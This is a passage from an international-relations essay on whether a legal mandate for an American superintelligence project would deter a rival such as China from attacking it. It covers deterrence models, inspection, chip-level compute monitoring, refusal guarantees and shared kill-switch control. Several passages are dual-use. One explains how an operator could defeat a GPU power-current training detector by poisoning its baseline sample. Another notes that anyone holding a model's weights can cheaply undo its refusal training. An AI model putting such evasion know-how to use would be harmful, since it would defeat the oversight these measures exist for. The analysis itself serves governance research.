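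Even a government set on preventive war may care who gets blamed. In 1914, as Levy recounts, German leaders wanted a war to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first, so that they would look like the injured party to their own public and to other countries. This concern affected the timing of the war but not the decision to fight. Similarly, a rival might wait for the owner of an approved AI project to break a condition of its mandate before attacking. But if the rival believed that the project was weeks from success, waiting would be too risky.

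## The institutionalist case: approval raises the cost of attack and coordinates others

In their reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin agree with realists that states are self-interested, that nobody can enforce agreements from above, and that states cooperate only where they have substantial interests in common. But they think Mearsheimer cannot explain why governments put so much money and effort into bodies such as NATO and the European Union if those bodies achieve almost nothing. Their explanation is that institutions give governments information about one another, make deals easier to reach and commitments more credible, and supply focal points. A focal point is a visible marker on which actors coordinate because each expects the others to use it.

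Keohane and Martin grant that powerful states shape institutions to suit themselves, but argue that rules can still change what a government finds worthwhile, even if that government helped write them. They also argue that the fear of relative gains varies in severity and that institutions can ease it by showing who is gaining what.

For institutionalists, then, approval of the American project could restrain China's leaders even if they don't respect international law for its own sake. It could change how other governments would respond to an attack, or China's leaders could learn something from it about Washington's aims. The theory does require a common interest, and the two governments have at least one, since both would lose from a war over a data centre.

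### Why governments seek approval they could do without

Powerful states often ask international bodies for permission to do things they could do anyway. In *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966), Claude argued that providing such permission had become one of the UN's main political functions, with governments using it as a dispenser of "politically significant approval and disapproval" of what states claim and do. He also observed that most statesmen are not content with naked power and want to believe, and want others to believe, that they hold it rightfully.

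The demand for approval has grown since then. In *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), Thompson counts seven Security Council resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with enforcement, during the whole Cold War and more than two hundred between 1990 and 2004. In the later period, the United States obtained the backing of the Council, NATO or both for nearly every military intervention, although it usually had the forces to act without them.

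Efficiency may be part of the reason. Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) distinguishes three motives for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. Ruling by fear is inefficient because it breeds resentment and works only while someone is watching. People who think a rule is legitimate mostly follow it without enforcement. An American government with an approved AI project might similarly have less need to bribe or threaten other countries into accepting it, and a government that attacked the project would have to overcome those countries' belief that the project was entitled to proceed.

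Hurd also makes the stronger claim that once a government has fully absorbed a rule, it doesn't weigh the advantages of breaking it, because the rule has become part of how it understands its own interests. Most governments treat their neighbours' borders this way. But a vote on a data centre could hardly produce such a habit within a few years.

Some bodies can confer much more legitimacy than others. Brewer, in *Collective Legitimization in International Organizations* (1972), argues that how much a body can confer depends on its audience, how many states belong to it and how widely they share influence within it. The Organization of American States and the Warsaw Pact could confer little during the Cold War because outsiders thought a single country dominated each. Beijing would probably see a group of American allies that approved an American AI project the same way.

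An institution's approval can also carry more weight on some subjects than on others. Brewer thought that the UN had gained standing on decolonization but lost it on collective security, apparently because it had supported the American intervention in Korea. A licensing body for AI could likewise lose much of its standing by approving one project that half its members distrusted.

### A limit that other states can see

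Erik Voeten's 2005 article on the political origins of the Security Council's power to legitimize force relies less on moral belief. Voeten argues that governments and citizens generally look to the Council for political reassurance about a war's consequences, rather than for an independent ruling on whether the war is just or lawful. A Council decision provides a widely accepted judgement on whether a use of force crosses a limit that other states should defend.

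Such a judgement helps other states coordinate their resistance to American power. They want to resist when it goes too far, but they also want to keep the benefits of cooperating with Washington. Resisting alone harms a country and usually fails, and governments disagree about how far is too far. If they all treat the Council's decision as the limit, each can expect others to join it when it objects. This works even if the Council is not especially fair or wise, as long as governments expect one another to follow its decisions.

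Approval could protect an AI project in the same way. If China attacked a project that had no mandate, governments would argue about whether the project had been a threat and whether China had acted in self-defence. Some would wait for intelligence, and others would wait to see what their neighbours did. If an international body had already declared the project acceptable, governments could treat the attack as a violation from the first day and respond together.

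This could add far more to the cost of attacking than the 3 assumed in the first numerical example. Suppose that thirty governments would restrict trade with China after an attack, but each only if at least nineteen others did, and that each country's restrictions would cost China 0.5 on the same scale. Without a marker such as the mandate, every government waits for the others, none acts, and attacking still costs China 10. If the mandate leads each to expect the others to act, all thirty do, even though their preferences haven't changed, and the cost rises to 25. In the first example, attacking averted an expected loss of 18, so China would now hold back.

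Larger stakes weaken this mechanism, just as they weaken a simple penalty. If ruin is a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the attack averts an expected loss of 180. Deterring it would take 340 countries of the same weight, more than the UN's 193 members. Coordination also doesn't sway governments that would refuse to punish China even if others did, perhaps because they depend on its trade. And a rival may gamble that the other countries will back out, since a response that requires at least twenty participants can collapse if a dozen drop out.

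A mandate with conditions creates a second visible limit, this one on the owner. If the owner exceeded a cap on computing power or used the system for a forbidden military purpose, other governments could coordinate against the owner instead. The rival might then attack with much less fear of isolation. Institutionalists would count this as an advantage because it gives the owner a reason to comply, but it makes the wording of the conditions very important. A vague condition would let China claim a breach and Washington deny it, and third states would again have nothing to coordinate on.

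### What a diverse body reveals

Thompson argues that an international body's approval is informative when its members disagree. The idea comes from research on committees in the US Congress. A committee of enthusiasts tells the chamber little by endorsing a bill, because it would have endorsed almost anything of that kind. A committee with varied members, whose median view is close to that of the whole chamber, is more credible. Thompson thinks the Security Council comes closest to this among international security bodies. Its fifteen members come from different regions and have different interests, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

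Suppose a voter in Brazil thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an American AI project is a bid for dominance. A coalition of American allies would approve every harmless project and 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, so its approval would lower the voter's estimate only to 29 per cent. A diverse council that approved 80 per cent of harmless projects and 20 per cent of dangerous ones would lower it to about 10 per cent. The council's approval is stronger evidence partly because it is harder to get, but some harmless projects would fail to get it.

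This mechanism mainly concerns the public. Thompson assumes that government leaders already understand the policy under discussion but don't know the other government's intentions. China's leaders, whose spies report on the project, would therefore learn little from the votes of Brazil or Kenya. They might learn more from what Washington gave up to win those votes.

A state that works through a diverse body loses some freedom of action, has to bargain with many governments, waits for their decision, and exposes its conduct to critical observers. Thompson calls these the costs of constraint and argues that a state with threatening aims would be unwilling to bear them, so accepting them is a costly signal that a state's aims are not threatening.

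Patell and Guest's objection to costly mandates applies to some of these costs, such as months of negotiation, which an aggressive owner might gladly accept. Loss of freedom is different because it can reduce the prize itself. In the earlier example, a condition that reliably ruled out dominance would take away all 50 that an aggressive owner hoped to gain, while a restrained owner would lose little or nothing by accepting it. But the condition would have to remain effective after the project succeeded, which a vote cannot ensure.

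Delay falls somewhere in between. Waiting a year for approval might matter little to an owner far ahead of its competitors, but an owner only slightly ahead could lose the race. If the slightly leading owner agreed to wait, that would be fairly good evidence that it did not expect to dominate, provided outsiders could tell that work had stopped.

### The Gulf War of 1990–91

Thompson tests the theory on the American response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The United States supplied most of the forces and could have fought without the UN, and its commanders found the coalition somewhat burdensome. Yet the United States went to the Security Council at every stage. According to Thompson, President George H. W. Bush and his advisers sought UN approval for its political advantages, including good relations with Moscow and less anti-American terrorism.

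Gaining these advantages meant acting later and with less freedom. The Council imposed a trade embargo on 6 August, but did not authorize force against ships that broke it until 25 August. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wanted to stop the ships at once. James Baker, the American secretary of state, insisted on waiting to keep the Soviet Union's support, and ships carrying supplies to Iraq sailed through in the meantime. The Americans also had to accept stricter wording on how much force they could use.

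The decision to go to war took until 29 November, when the Council passed Resolution 678. Washington wanted an early deadline for Iraq to withdraw. The Soviets asked for 31 January, and the parties settled on a French compromise of 15 January. Waiting gave the Iraqi army time to dig in and the American antiwar movement time to grow.

In return, almost forty countries sent personnel and foreign governments contributed about $54 billion. The resolution may only have been a sign of support that already existed, but Thompson answers that many of these governments were badly torn. By November, Canada, the Soviet Union, and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made the Council's approval a condition of supporting an offensive. This is good evidence that approval mattered to them, although a government may also state such a condition to extract concessions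 or postpone a decision.

Approval helped leaders justify the war to their own citizens. François Mitterrand, the French president, thought the right of self-defence in the UN Charter was a sufficient legal basis for the war but would not persuade the public. "Fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers," he told Baker. Leaders who presented the war as an international concern could support it without seeming to take orders from Washington.

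The Soviet Union's position was the closest to that of a rival facing an AI project. It was a nuclear power whose main competitor was sending a huge army into a region where both had long sought influence, and a Soviet official complained that nothing guaranteed the Americans would leave Saudi Arabia afterwards. American patience seems to have helped win the Soviet vote for the resolution. In early November, before the vote, Mikhail Gorbachev told Baker that the Soviets had noticed "you are not losing your cool".

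But Moscow had a veto, so it could block the resolution as well as learn from it. It stood to lose influence in the Gulf, which is much less than the near-total disempowerment that China might expect from an American superintelligence. It could also see whether the Americans kept to their limits, because an advance on Baghdad would have been hard to hide. A rival may find it much harder to tell whether developers have taken an AI system beyond its approved purpose.

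The end of the Gulf War supports the institutionalist case. American forces had defeated the Iraqi army, and polls had shown strong public support for removing Saddam Hussein. Bush stopped short of doing so, and later explained that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the UN had authorized. The United States thus kept to its mandate even though it had overwhelming local superiority and no longer needed the coalition's help to win. Thompson acknowledges that Bush had other reasons, including the cost of an occupation and fear of a power vacuum. The United States also still needed other countries for many purposes, while an actor with a decisive strategic advantage might not.

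Hurd's theory suggests that people supported the coalition's war because they thought the Council's decisions ought to be respected. But Thompson thinks they mainly took those decisions as evidence that the war served common interests. Thompson notes that delegates hardly ever called the Council legitimate in 325 pages of its debates. That test seems weak, since the delegates constantly spoke of the will of the international community, which may express the same idea.

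Opinion polls are more helpful. In October 1990, 75 per cent of French respondents approved of using force, but in early November only 42 per cent approved of French participation. Thompson argues that people who felt a duty to uphold the Council's decision would have been readier for France to take part. Whatever explains the gap, foreign publics might also readily agree that China had been wrong to attack an approved AI project and still prefer that other countries bear the burden of punishing it.

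### Three different audience costs

Leaders can face audience costs for backing down in a public dispute as well as for breaking a promise. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) presents a formal model of a public crisis in which each of two governments can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. These costs of backing down rise as the confrontation goes on. A leader who was only bluffing would want to give up early, so one who stays in reveals a real willingness to fight. Autocrats can face such costs too, if powerful people around them can unite against a leader who has lost face.

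In a dispute over an AI project, an attacker, the project's sponsor and a rival that stands down could each incur audience costs, and a mandate would affect each party's costs differently.

An attacker would have more to lose if it had publicly promised to respect the mandate. China would have made such a promise if it had joined the licensing agreement or voted for the project. It could avoid the commitment by abstaining, as it did on Resolution 678. Other governments might still punish it for aggression, but it would not have broken its word. An institutionalist would therefore care a great deal about how China voted, and would expect an attacker to have more to lose under a unanimous mandate than under one passed by a bare majority.

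Even an attack on a target without a mandate harms the attacker politically. In 1998, the United States bombed a chemical plant in Sudan that it linked to al-Qaeda. An American official told Thompson that the strike had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". This damage is part of the ordinary cost of attacking, *C*, which a mandate would increase. The United States was willing to accept it even though its survival was not at stake.

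The sponsor would face an audience cost for breaking the terms of its own mandate, for instance by giving the system control of weapons after promising voters and allies never to do so. This cost matters most to a frightened rival because it could lower *q*, the rival's estimate of the chance of ruin, but it is also the most vulnerable to the power shift problem.

The last cost falls on a rival leader who threatens the project and then stands down. Suppose China's leaders have publicly sworn to stop it. If they then do nothing, they look weak, and each further warning makes them look weaker. A mandate could give them a way out, because they could say that their pressure had forced Washington to submit to international review and that they would wait for the body's next report.

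The earlier rule for attacking can include this cost. Let *B* be the rival leaders' cost of backing down after a public threat. They attack if

*s* × *q* × *L* + *B* > *C*

The calmest rival in the first set of examples put the chance of ruin at 10 per cent. It had no reason to attack, because an attack would avert an expected loss of 6 but bring a loss of 10. If its leaders would also lose 5 by backing down after a public threat, attacking would avert a total loss of 11, and they would attack to save face. A mandate that halved the embarrassment of backing down would reduce that total to 8.5, and they would hold back even if no other government cared about the mandate.

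Giving a rival's leader an excuse to back down may be the least appreciated benefit of authorization, but it is a drawback for anyone who relies on threats to keep the peace. In Fearon's model, threats are informative because backing down hurts the leader who made them. A leader with an easy excuse can bluff at less risk, so the project's owner has less reason to believe the threat. The benefit also disappears if the rival never threatened in public. For example, no audience will know if a cyber unit cancels an attack it prepared in secret.

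### Protecting a target instead of licensing an attacker

Most of this theory concerns states that want to use force. Claude describes governments seeking approval for their own actions, Voeten explains why intervening without the Council's support hurts a state, and Thompson's main case is an American war. An AI mandate would instead approve a project that someone else wants to attack, and this evidence does not establish that approval would protect it.

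The UN Charter already forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. Even without approval for the project, a Chinese missile strike on an American data centre would therefore normally be illegal, and China would lack the political cover that the United States obtained in 1990. A mandate would add to this mainly by making it harder for China to argue that the project was so dangerous that the ordinary rule should not apply.

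Hurd comes closest to offering evidence on whether recognition protects potential targets. Canada could not stop an American invasion, and many other borders are just as hard to defend, yet they last. By Hurd's count in 1999, conquest had eliminated only one recognized state since 1945, South Vietnam. Communities that other governments did not recognize as states were conquered much more often. Recognition seems to have protected states even without an army to enforce it, and an AI mandate would have to protect a project in roughly the same way.

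Hurd's counterexample is Bosnia-Herzegovina, which had international recognition in 1992 but too few forces to deter an attack, and quickly lost much of its territory. Most indefensible borders also belong to countries whose neighbours have no reason to fear them. The United States leaves Canada alone, but Canada is not about to become overwhelmingly powerful. Hurd's mechanism also works when a government never thinks of attacking, but in the opening case Chinese officials have already drawn up plans and are weighing them, so the mandate would have to persuade them not to attack.

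A target can also try to use legitimacy for itself. Hurd later argued that Libya helped to end UN sanctions against it by convincing other governments that the sanctions were unjustified. Wong was not persuaded in a review of that work, because support for sanctions tends to wear away anyway.

The coordination argument carries over best from approval of attackers to approval of targets. A marker that shows when a state has gone too far can work whether the state invades a country or wrecks its computers, as long as third states agree on what happened and who did it. The mechanism should therefore be strongest against a missile strike and much weaker against a cooling-system fault that might have been an accident.

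The information argument applies only partly to an AI project. A diverse body's approval could help a third government persuade its citizens to support sanctions against the attacker, as it helped Mitterrand to support a war. Approval is less certain to reassure the rival's own leaders. Thompson's theory is about how constraints reassure bystanders, and it does not extend to the state being coerced. The Americans' decision to go to the UN did not make Iraq feel safer. China could be a bystander to an AI project that was not directed against it, but its leaders would be trying to find out whether they were the target.

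An attacker can also claim legitimacy. Brewer notes that the UN's declaration against colonialism became a justification for India's seizure of Goa from Portugal in 1961. An AI body would presumably endorse some principle, such as a duty not to endanger humanity. A rival could invoke that principle against a project the body had approved, especially after an accident, and some governments would probably agree.

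The commitment problem makes the reversal hardest for the sponsor's audience cost. In 1990 the Council was judging a single intervention with a limited aim, and Thompson says that commitment problems matter less in such episodes. In a footnote, Thompson concedes that international organizations increase the penalty for abandoning a commitment but typically cannot solve the problem for powerful states, citing the American decision to bypass the UN before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An AI mandate would have to bind a government that might be far more powerful than the United States was then, and Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs would restrain it.

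Research on audience costs faces the same difficulty. Moon and Souva argue in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* (2016) that these costs can help when states are uncertain about each other, but that commitment problems are more central to some conflicts. If China's leaders feared an American project because they had misread Washington's present aims, a costly public mandate might correct them. It would do little to ease their fear of what a later president might do with the finished system.

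## The conditional case: permission counts only with inspection or shared control

Realists and institutionalists disagree mostly about what a legal act can achieve by itself. On the conditional view, a mandate reassures a rival only to the extent that it reveals what the project is building or limits what the owner can do with the result. A vote alone does neither. But if Washington had to admit inspectors to win the vote, or give other governments the power to shut the project down, China's leaders would have a better reason to drop any plans to threaten it.

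### How much a rival learns from approval

In the first numerical example, the rival put the chance of ruin at 0.3, and an attack had a 60 per cent chance of working. Attacking averted an expected loss of 18, at a cost of 10 without a mandate and 13 with one. That example treated the mandate purely as a cost. Approval is also evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much the evidence is worth:

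belief after a pass = *q* × *d* / (*q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *b*)

Here *d* and *b* are the shares of dangerous and benign projects that pass. A dangerous project is one that would ruin the rival if left alone.

Suppose a licensing body approves 90 per cent of benign projects and 80 per cent of dangerous ones, because it relies mostly on what applicants write about themselves. Out of 1,000 projects like the one in the example, 300 are dangerous and 700 are benign. The body approves 240 of the dangerous projects and 630 of the benign ones, so 240 of the 870 approved projects are dangerous. Approval therefore lowers the rival's estimate of the probability that the project is dangerous from 0.3 to 0.276. An attack now averts an expected loss of 16.6, which is still more than 13.

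Suppose instead that inspectors examine the projects, and that 95 per cent of benign projects and 20 per cent of dangerous ones pass. Then 665 benign projects and 60 dangerous ones pass, and the rival believes that a project that has passed has a 0.083 probability of being dangerous. Attacking it would avert an expected loss of 5.0, half the loss the rival would incur by attacking without a mandate, so the rival holds back even if no international body has approved the project. Inspection would still prevent the attack if it caught only about 56 per cent of dangerous projects instead of 80 per cent.

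Failing an inspection gives a rival more reason to attack. In this example, 240 dangerous projects and 35 benign ones fail, so a rival that hears of a failure should put the chance that the project is dangerous at 0.87, and an attack would avert a loss of 52. One benign project in twenty fails by mistake, which leaves its owner in far more danger than without an inspection. An owner could avoid this risk by refusing inspection, but refusing would make the rival suspicious.

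### What inspectors take home with them

An owner with no violations to hide may still refuse inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why states spend so heavily on weapons when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of cheating is not a sufficient explanation, because a state can dispel that fear by allowing inspections. But inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons can also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to be transparent enough to reassure the monitoring state and secure enough for the inspected state, and sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

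Their model sets a lower limit on access. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let *G* be what success would gain the cheating state, *k* what the effort costs, and *S* the most that the other side could offer as a reward for complying. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the state complies if

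[*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, monitoring must expose at least 44 per cent of unfinished efforts when *λ* is 0.2, and at least 79 per cent when *λ* is 0.3. By the same logic, the sooner an AI project could reach a decisive capability, the more intrusive its inspectors would have to be.

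Inspection reaches its upper limit when the rival has learned so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. This is another commitment problem, but here the rival is the one that can't credibly promise not to use what it has seen.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in American dealings with Iraq after 1991, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. Between the wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have needed, because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weak. The most successful agreements of the period covered only the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

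In the running example, the trade-off can undo the effect of a mandate. If the American owner keeps inspectors away from its most sensitive work, so that 60 per cent of dangerous projects pass, the rival's belief that the project is dangerous falls only to 0.213. If the project also has a mandate, an attack averts 12.8 at a cost of 13, and the rival barely holds back. But if the inspectors also learned enough about the site to raise the attack's chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent, an attack would avert 17.0, and the rival would go ahead. The table treats the mandate as uninformative wherever inspectors have examined the project.

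| What the project has passed | Rival's belief | Chance that an attack works | Expected loss averted | Cost of attacking | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.300 | 0.6 | 18.0 | 10 | Attacks |
| Mandate alone | 0.276 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 13 | Attacks |
| Deep inspection alone | 0.083 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10 | Holds back |
| Mandate and shallow inspection | 0.213 | 0.6 | 12.8 | 13 | Holds back, barely |
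| Mandate and shallow inspection that exposes the site | 0.213 | 0.8 | 17.0 | 13 | Attacks |

A deep inspection would still deter an attack despite the same leak, because with the rival's belief at 0.083, even an attack with an 80 per cent chance of success averts only 6.6. The owner should worry most about an inspection that exposes the site without settling what is inside it, which is the likely result if the owner bargains hard to keep inspectors out of the important rooms.

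The severity of the trade-off depends on what else the site contains. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling it into weapons. Inspectors could enforce the production ban at a few large, slow plants, but to enforce the assembly ban they would have to search many military bases for a small activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspection is also less risky where civilian firms run the sites and a free press already reports much of what inspectors would see. A commercial data centre in Texas should therefore be easier to open to inspectors than a military one in either country, though the difference shrinks as armed forces come to depend on commercial ones.

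### Whether inspectors could see enough

Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), doubts that the United States and China can follow each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Governments mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and training data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also come faster than an intelligence agency could report it, and development takes place at many laboratories, some with several sites. It is also hard to tell whether a spy is measuring a rival's progress or stealing its technology.

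These problems could cause both false alarms and missed threats. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new kind of model. But Arnold is mainly discussing states that have to rely on espionage. Invited inspectors would be less provocative than spies and could visit all the sites on an agreed list, although they would still have to know what to look for.

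Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic, and their argument applies to invited inspectors too. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They compared how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it has spread through the armed forces and the economy. A warship doesn't look like a cargo ship, so states could limit warships without inspecting them. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so states need inspectors there, but those inspectors learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. States reached almost no agreements on widespread technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fell into it during the Cold War, when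 American officials thought a ban would need on-site inspection, and they would not accept the security risks.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, they reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear plants. They argue that to verify what a general-purpose model is for, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for using it, and that no great power would hand these over. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would give military AI systems distinct hardware or other markers so that outsiders could recognize them. Such markers might help with drones, but they would help much less in the opening case, where China's leaders fear a general-purpose system that could be dangerous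 without a military label.

The dead-zone argument assumes that inspectors have to see an owner's secrets to check them. Much of the technical research on AI verification aims to make that unnecessary.

### Checking a project without reading its secrets

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, since these are hard to run unnoticed. Inspectors would have to establish that the owner had described its declared work truthfully, that the resulting models had the required properties, that known data centres were doing nothing else, and that the owner had no hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent ways of gathering evidence. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example,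 power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

Machines would do most of the inspection, to protect secrets. The owner could log snapshots of a model during training, and a verifier could later rerun parts of the process to check that the log was accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to do this on a neutral group of computers that both sides trust, because mathematical proofs that reveal nothing beyond the claim being checked would take too much computing at this scale. It also describes a monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure that would destroy its secrets if anyone broke in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record all of a cluster's traffic for later checking, but offers only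 a schematic design. In principle, a rival could learn that a project had kept to its terms without learning how to copy it.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the hardware methods until research advances substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews could be used much sooner, and their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also call the field nascent and warn that some of the research must start early because it has to be done in sequence. If governments wait for a crisis before funding this research, whistleblowers and interviews might be the only methods ready to use.

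Researchers have begun to test the sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip idled, answered prompts and ran training. Kimpson then fitted a detector using only the permitted work, which was everything except training. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches in which the chip was secretly training, including training disguised in five different ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Current readings also reveal much less than a copy of the code.

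The monitor's weak point is the sample of normal work used to set its alarm level. An operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors record that sample can defeat the monitor. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 in the sample reduced detection of one disguised run to zero, and no alarm warned of the failure. Kimpson used only one chip and a very small model, and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to the detector.

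A bigger limitation here is that this method catches training by owners who have promised not to train, while the owner of an approved project would be training openly. The rival would want to know what the model would be able to do, which power readings cannot show. Once AI systems do the research themselves, much of an intelligence recursion might also consist of running finished models, which would count as permitted use under the monitoring. Baker and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Even if inspectors can verify that a model stayed below a limit on computing power or test scores, someone has to show separately that the limit addresses the actual danger.

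Inspectors would also have to look for a second project, because a clean inspection of the declared data centre reassures a rival less if the owner might have a hidden one. That possibility would not make an attack on the declared site more useful, since the hidden project would survive. It would more likely push the rival towards targets that both projects needed, such as chip factories or key scientists, which a mandate for one named project might not cover.

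### How fast a finding goes stale

An inspection report goes out of date just as a mandate does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². The researchers concede that better algorithms and data are rapidly increasing the capability developers can get from the same amount of computing. A run of a size that looked harmless when the parties signed could be dangerous a few years later and still be within the limit, so the draft lets the parties change the thresholds. The researchers also accept that verification may leak sensitive information, because they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

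In the running example, the rival's belief that the project was dangerous stood at 0.083 after a deep inspection. Without a mandate, the rival attacks once that belief passes about 0.167. If a project that was still safe had a 2 per cent chance of becoming dangerous in each following month, through a new training method or a discovery about what the model can do, the belief would reach that threshold in just under five months. At 5 per cent a month, it would take less than two. Inspectors would have to return before the threshold was reached, or stay permanently.

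Inspection may be manageable if progress is gradual. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, which would give inspectors time to update their findings. Inspection would be much harder during rapid recursive self-improvement, when a rival would most want to know what was happening. To address this, a mandate could automatically suspend approval whenever inspectors lost access. The rival would then get a warning that did not depend on another vote, although it might respond by attacking.

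### Closing off what the owner could do later

Inspectors can report only on the systems they examine, so they cannot show how the owner will behave once it is much stronger, which is the power-shift problem from the realist case. Foreclosure guarantees would make the owner unable to take the action rivals fear, so rivals would not have to rely on its goodwill.

Patell and Guest consider two guarantees that an AI's owner could offer. The first is that its systems lack certain capabilities, such as designing decisive weapons. The second is that the systems would refuse to use those capabilities even if their operators asked. To provide the first, developers would have to suppress capabilities that tend to appear on their own as models improve. The second is difficult because nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode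 what it has learned, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rival would therefore need evidence that nobody had changed the model since inspectors examined it.

The guarantee would also have to cover whatever the AI helped to create. A system that refused to design weapons might still make a discovery in physics that human engineers used to build them, or help to build a successor that didn't refuse. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could decline to work on any successor without the same guarantee, but they see serious dangers in this. Developers need to be able to change a system's goals to correct faults, and this kind of guarantee would deliberately make that difficult. The guarantee could reassure a rival about American dominance but make the rival more afraid of an accident.

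More modest measures would leave the owner able to break its word but make doing so harder or more expensive. The owner could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how its AI should behave. It could hand over assets that it would get back only if it kept its promises. Special hardware might block particular capabilities, though Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. They think several such measures together might be enough, because a rival does not need certainty.

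### Sharing control: the Intelsat model

The owner could give other governments the means to stop the machine, instead of relying on a restriction built into it. The philosopher William MacAskill sketches such an arrangement in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he calls it work in progress and says its details are almost certainly wrong. It is modeled on Intelsat, the international consortium that ran the first global system of communications satellites. In "Intelsat for AGI", a group of countries would fund one project, hire companies to do the work, and ban frontier training anywhere else on their territory.

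The founders would be the United States, four allies with which it already shares intelligence, and four countries that are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train their own frontier models. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote. Half the computing power would be in the United States. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted.

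Most decisions would need a simple majority, so Washington could make them alone. Forethought gives two versions of the rule for major decisions, such as when to deploy a model. The summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which gives the allies a veto. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share, and all the founders together would hold just enough, at 67 per cent. But a rival's lawyers would notice that if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares dropped out of the count, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and Washington could make even the major decisions alone.

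The kill switches matter more than the votes because they are supposed to work even if the American government stops obeying the rules. Let *v* be the chance that outsiders would stop the project before it ruined the rival. The chance of ruin falls from *q* to *q* × (1 − *v*). In the running example, if the project has no mandate, the rival holds back when *v* is above about 44 per cent. Suppose that any one founder could use the switches, and that each of America's eight partners had a 10 per cent chance of doing so when it mattered. If the partners decided independently, the chance that at least one would act is 57 per cent, and an attack would avert only 7.7. If they always acted together, because all eight depended on American protection, the chance would be 10 per cent. An attack would then avert 16.2, so the rival would attack even if the project had a mandate.

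A rival would therefore want to know how independent the partners were, and whether the switches would still work after American troops had surrounded the building. Splitting the weights is meant to guard against the same kind of takeover. But a model has to be usable wherever it runs, and half of this one would run in the United States. The protection would depend on hardware that could keep a government out of machines on its own territory, and a rival would again face the problem of verifying that it worked.

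Shared control could also help with an accident, which a promise of good conduct cannot. Letting several governments shut down a failing system is probably safer than letting only one do so, provided that someone notices the failure in time and that neither a mistake nor a hacker can trigger a shutdown.

The equity offers outsiders less. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population. China would be outside the founding group and would receive roughly 0.9 per cent if every country qualified. It would also get limited access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. In return, it would have to give up its own frontier training. The treaty is also interim. Members would replace it within five years of reaching AGI, or in 2045 if that came first, so a rival could not know which rules would apply when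 the owner was most powerful.

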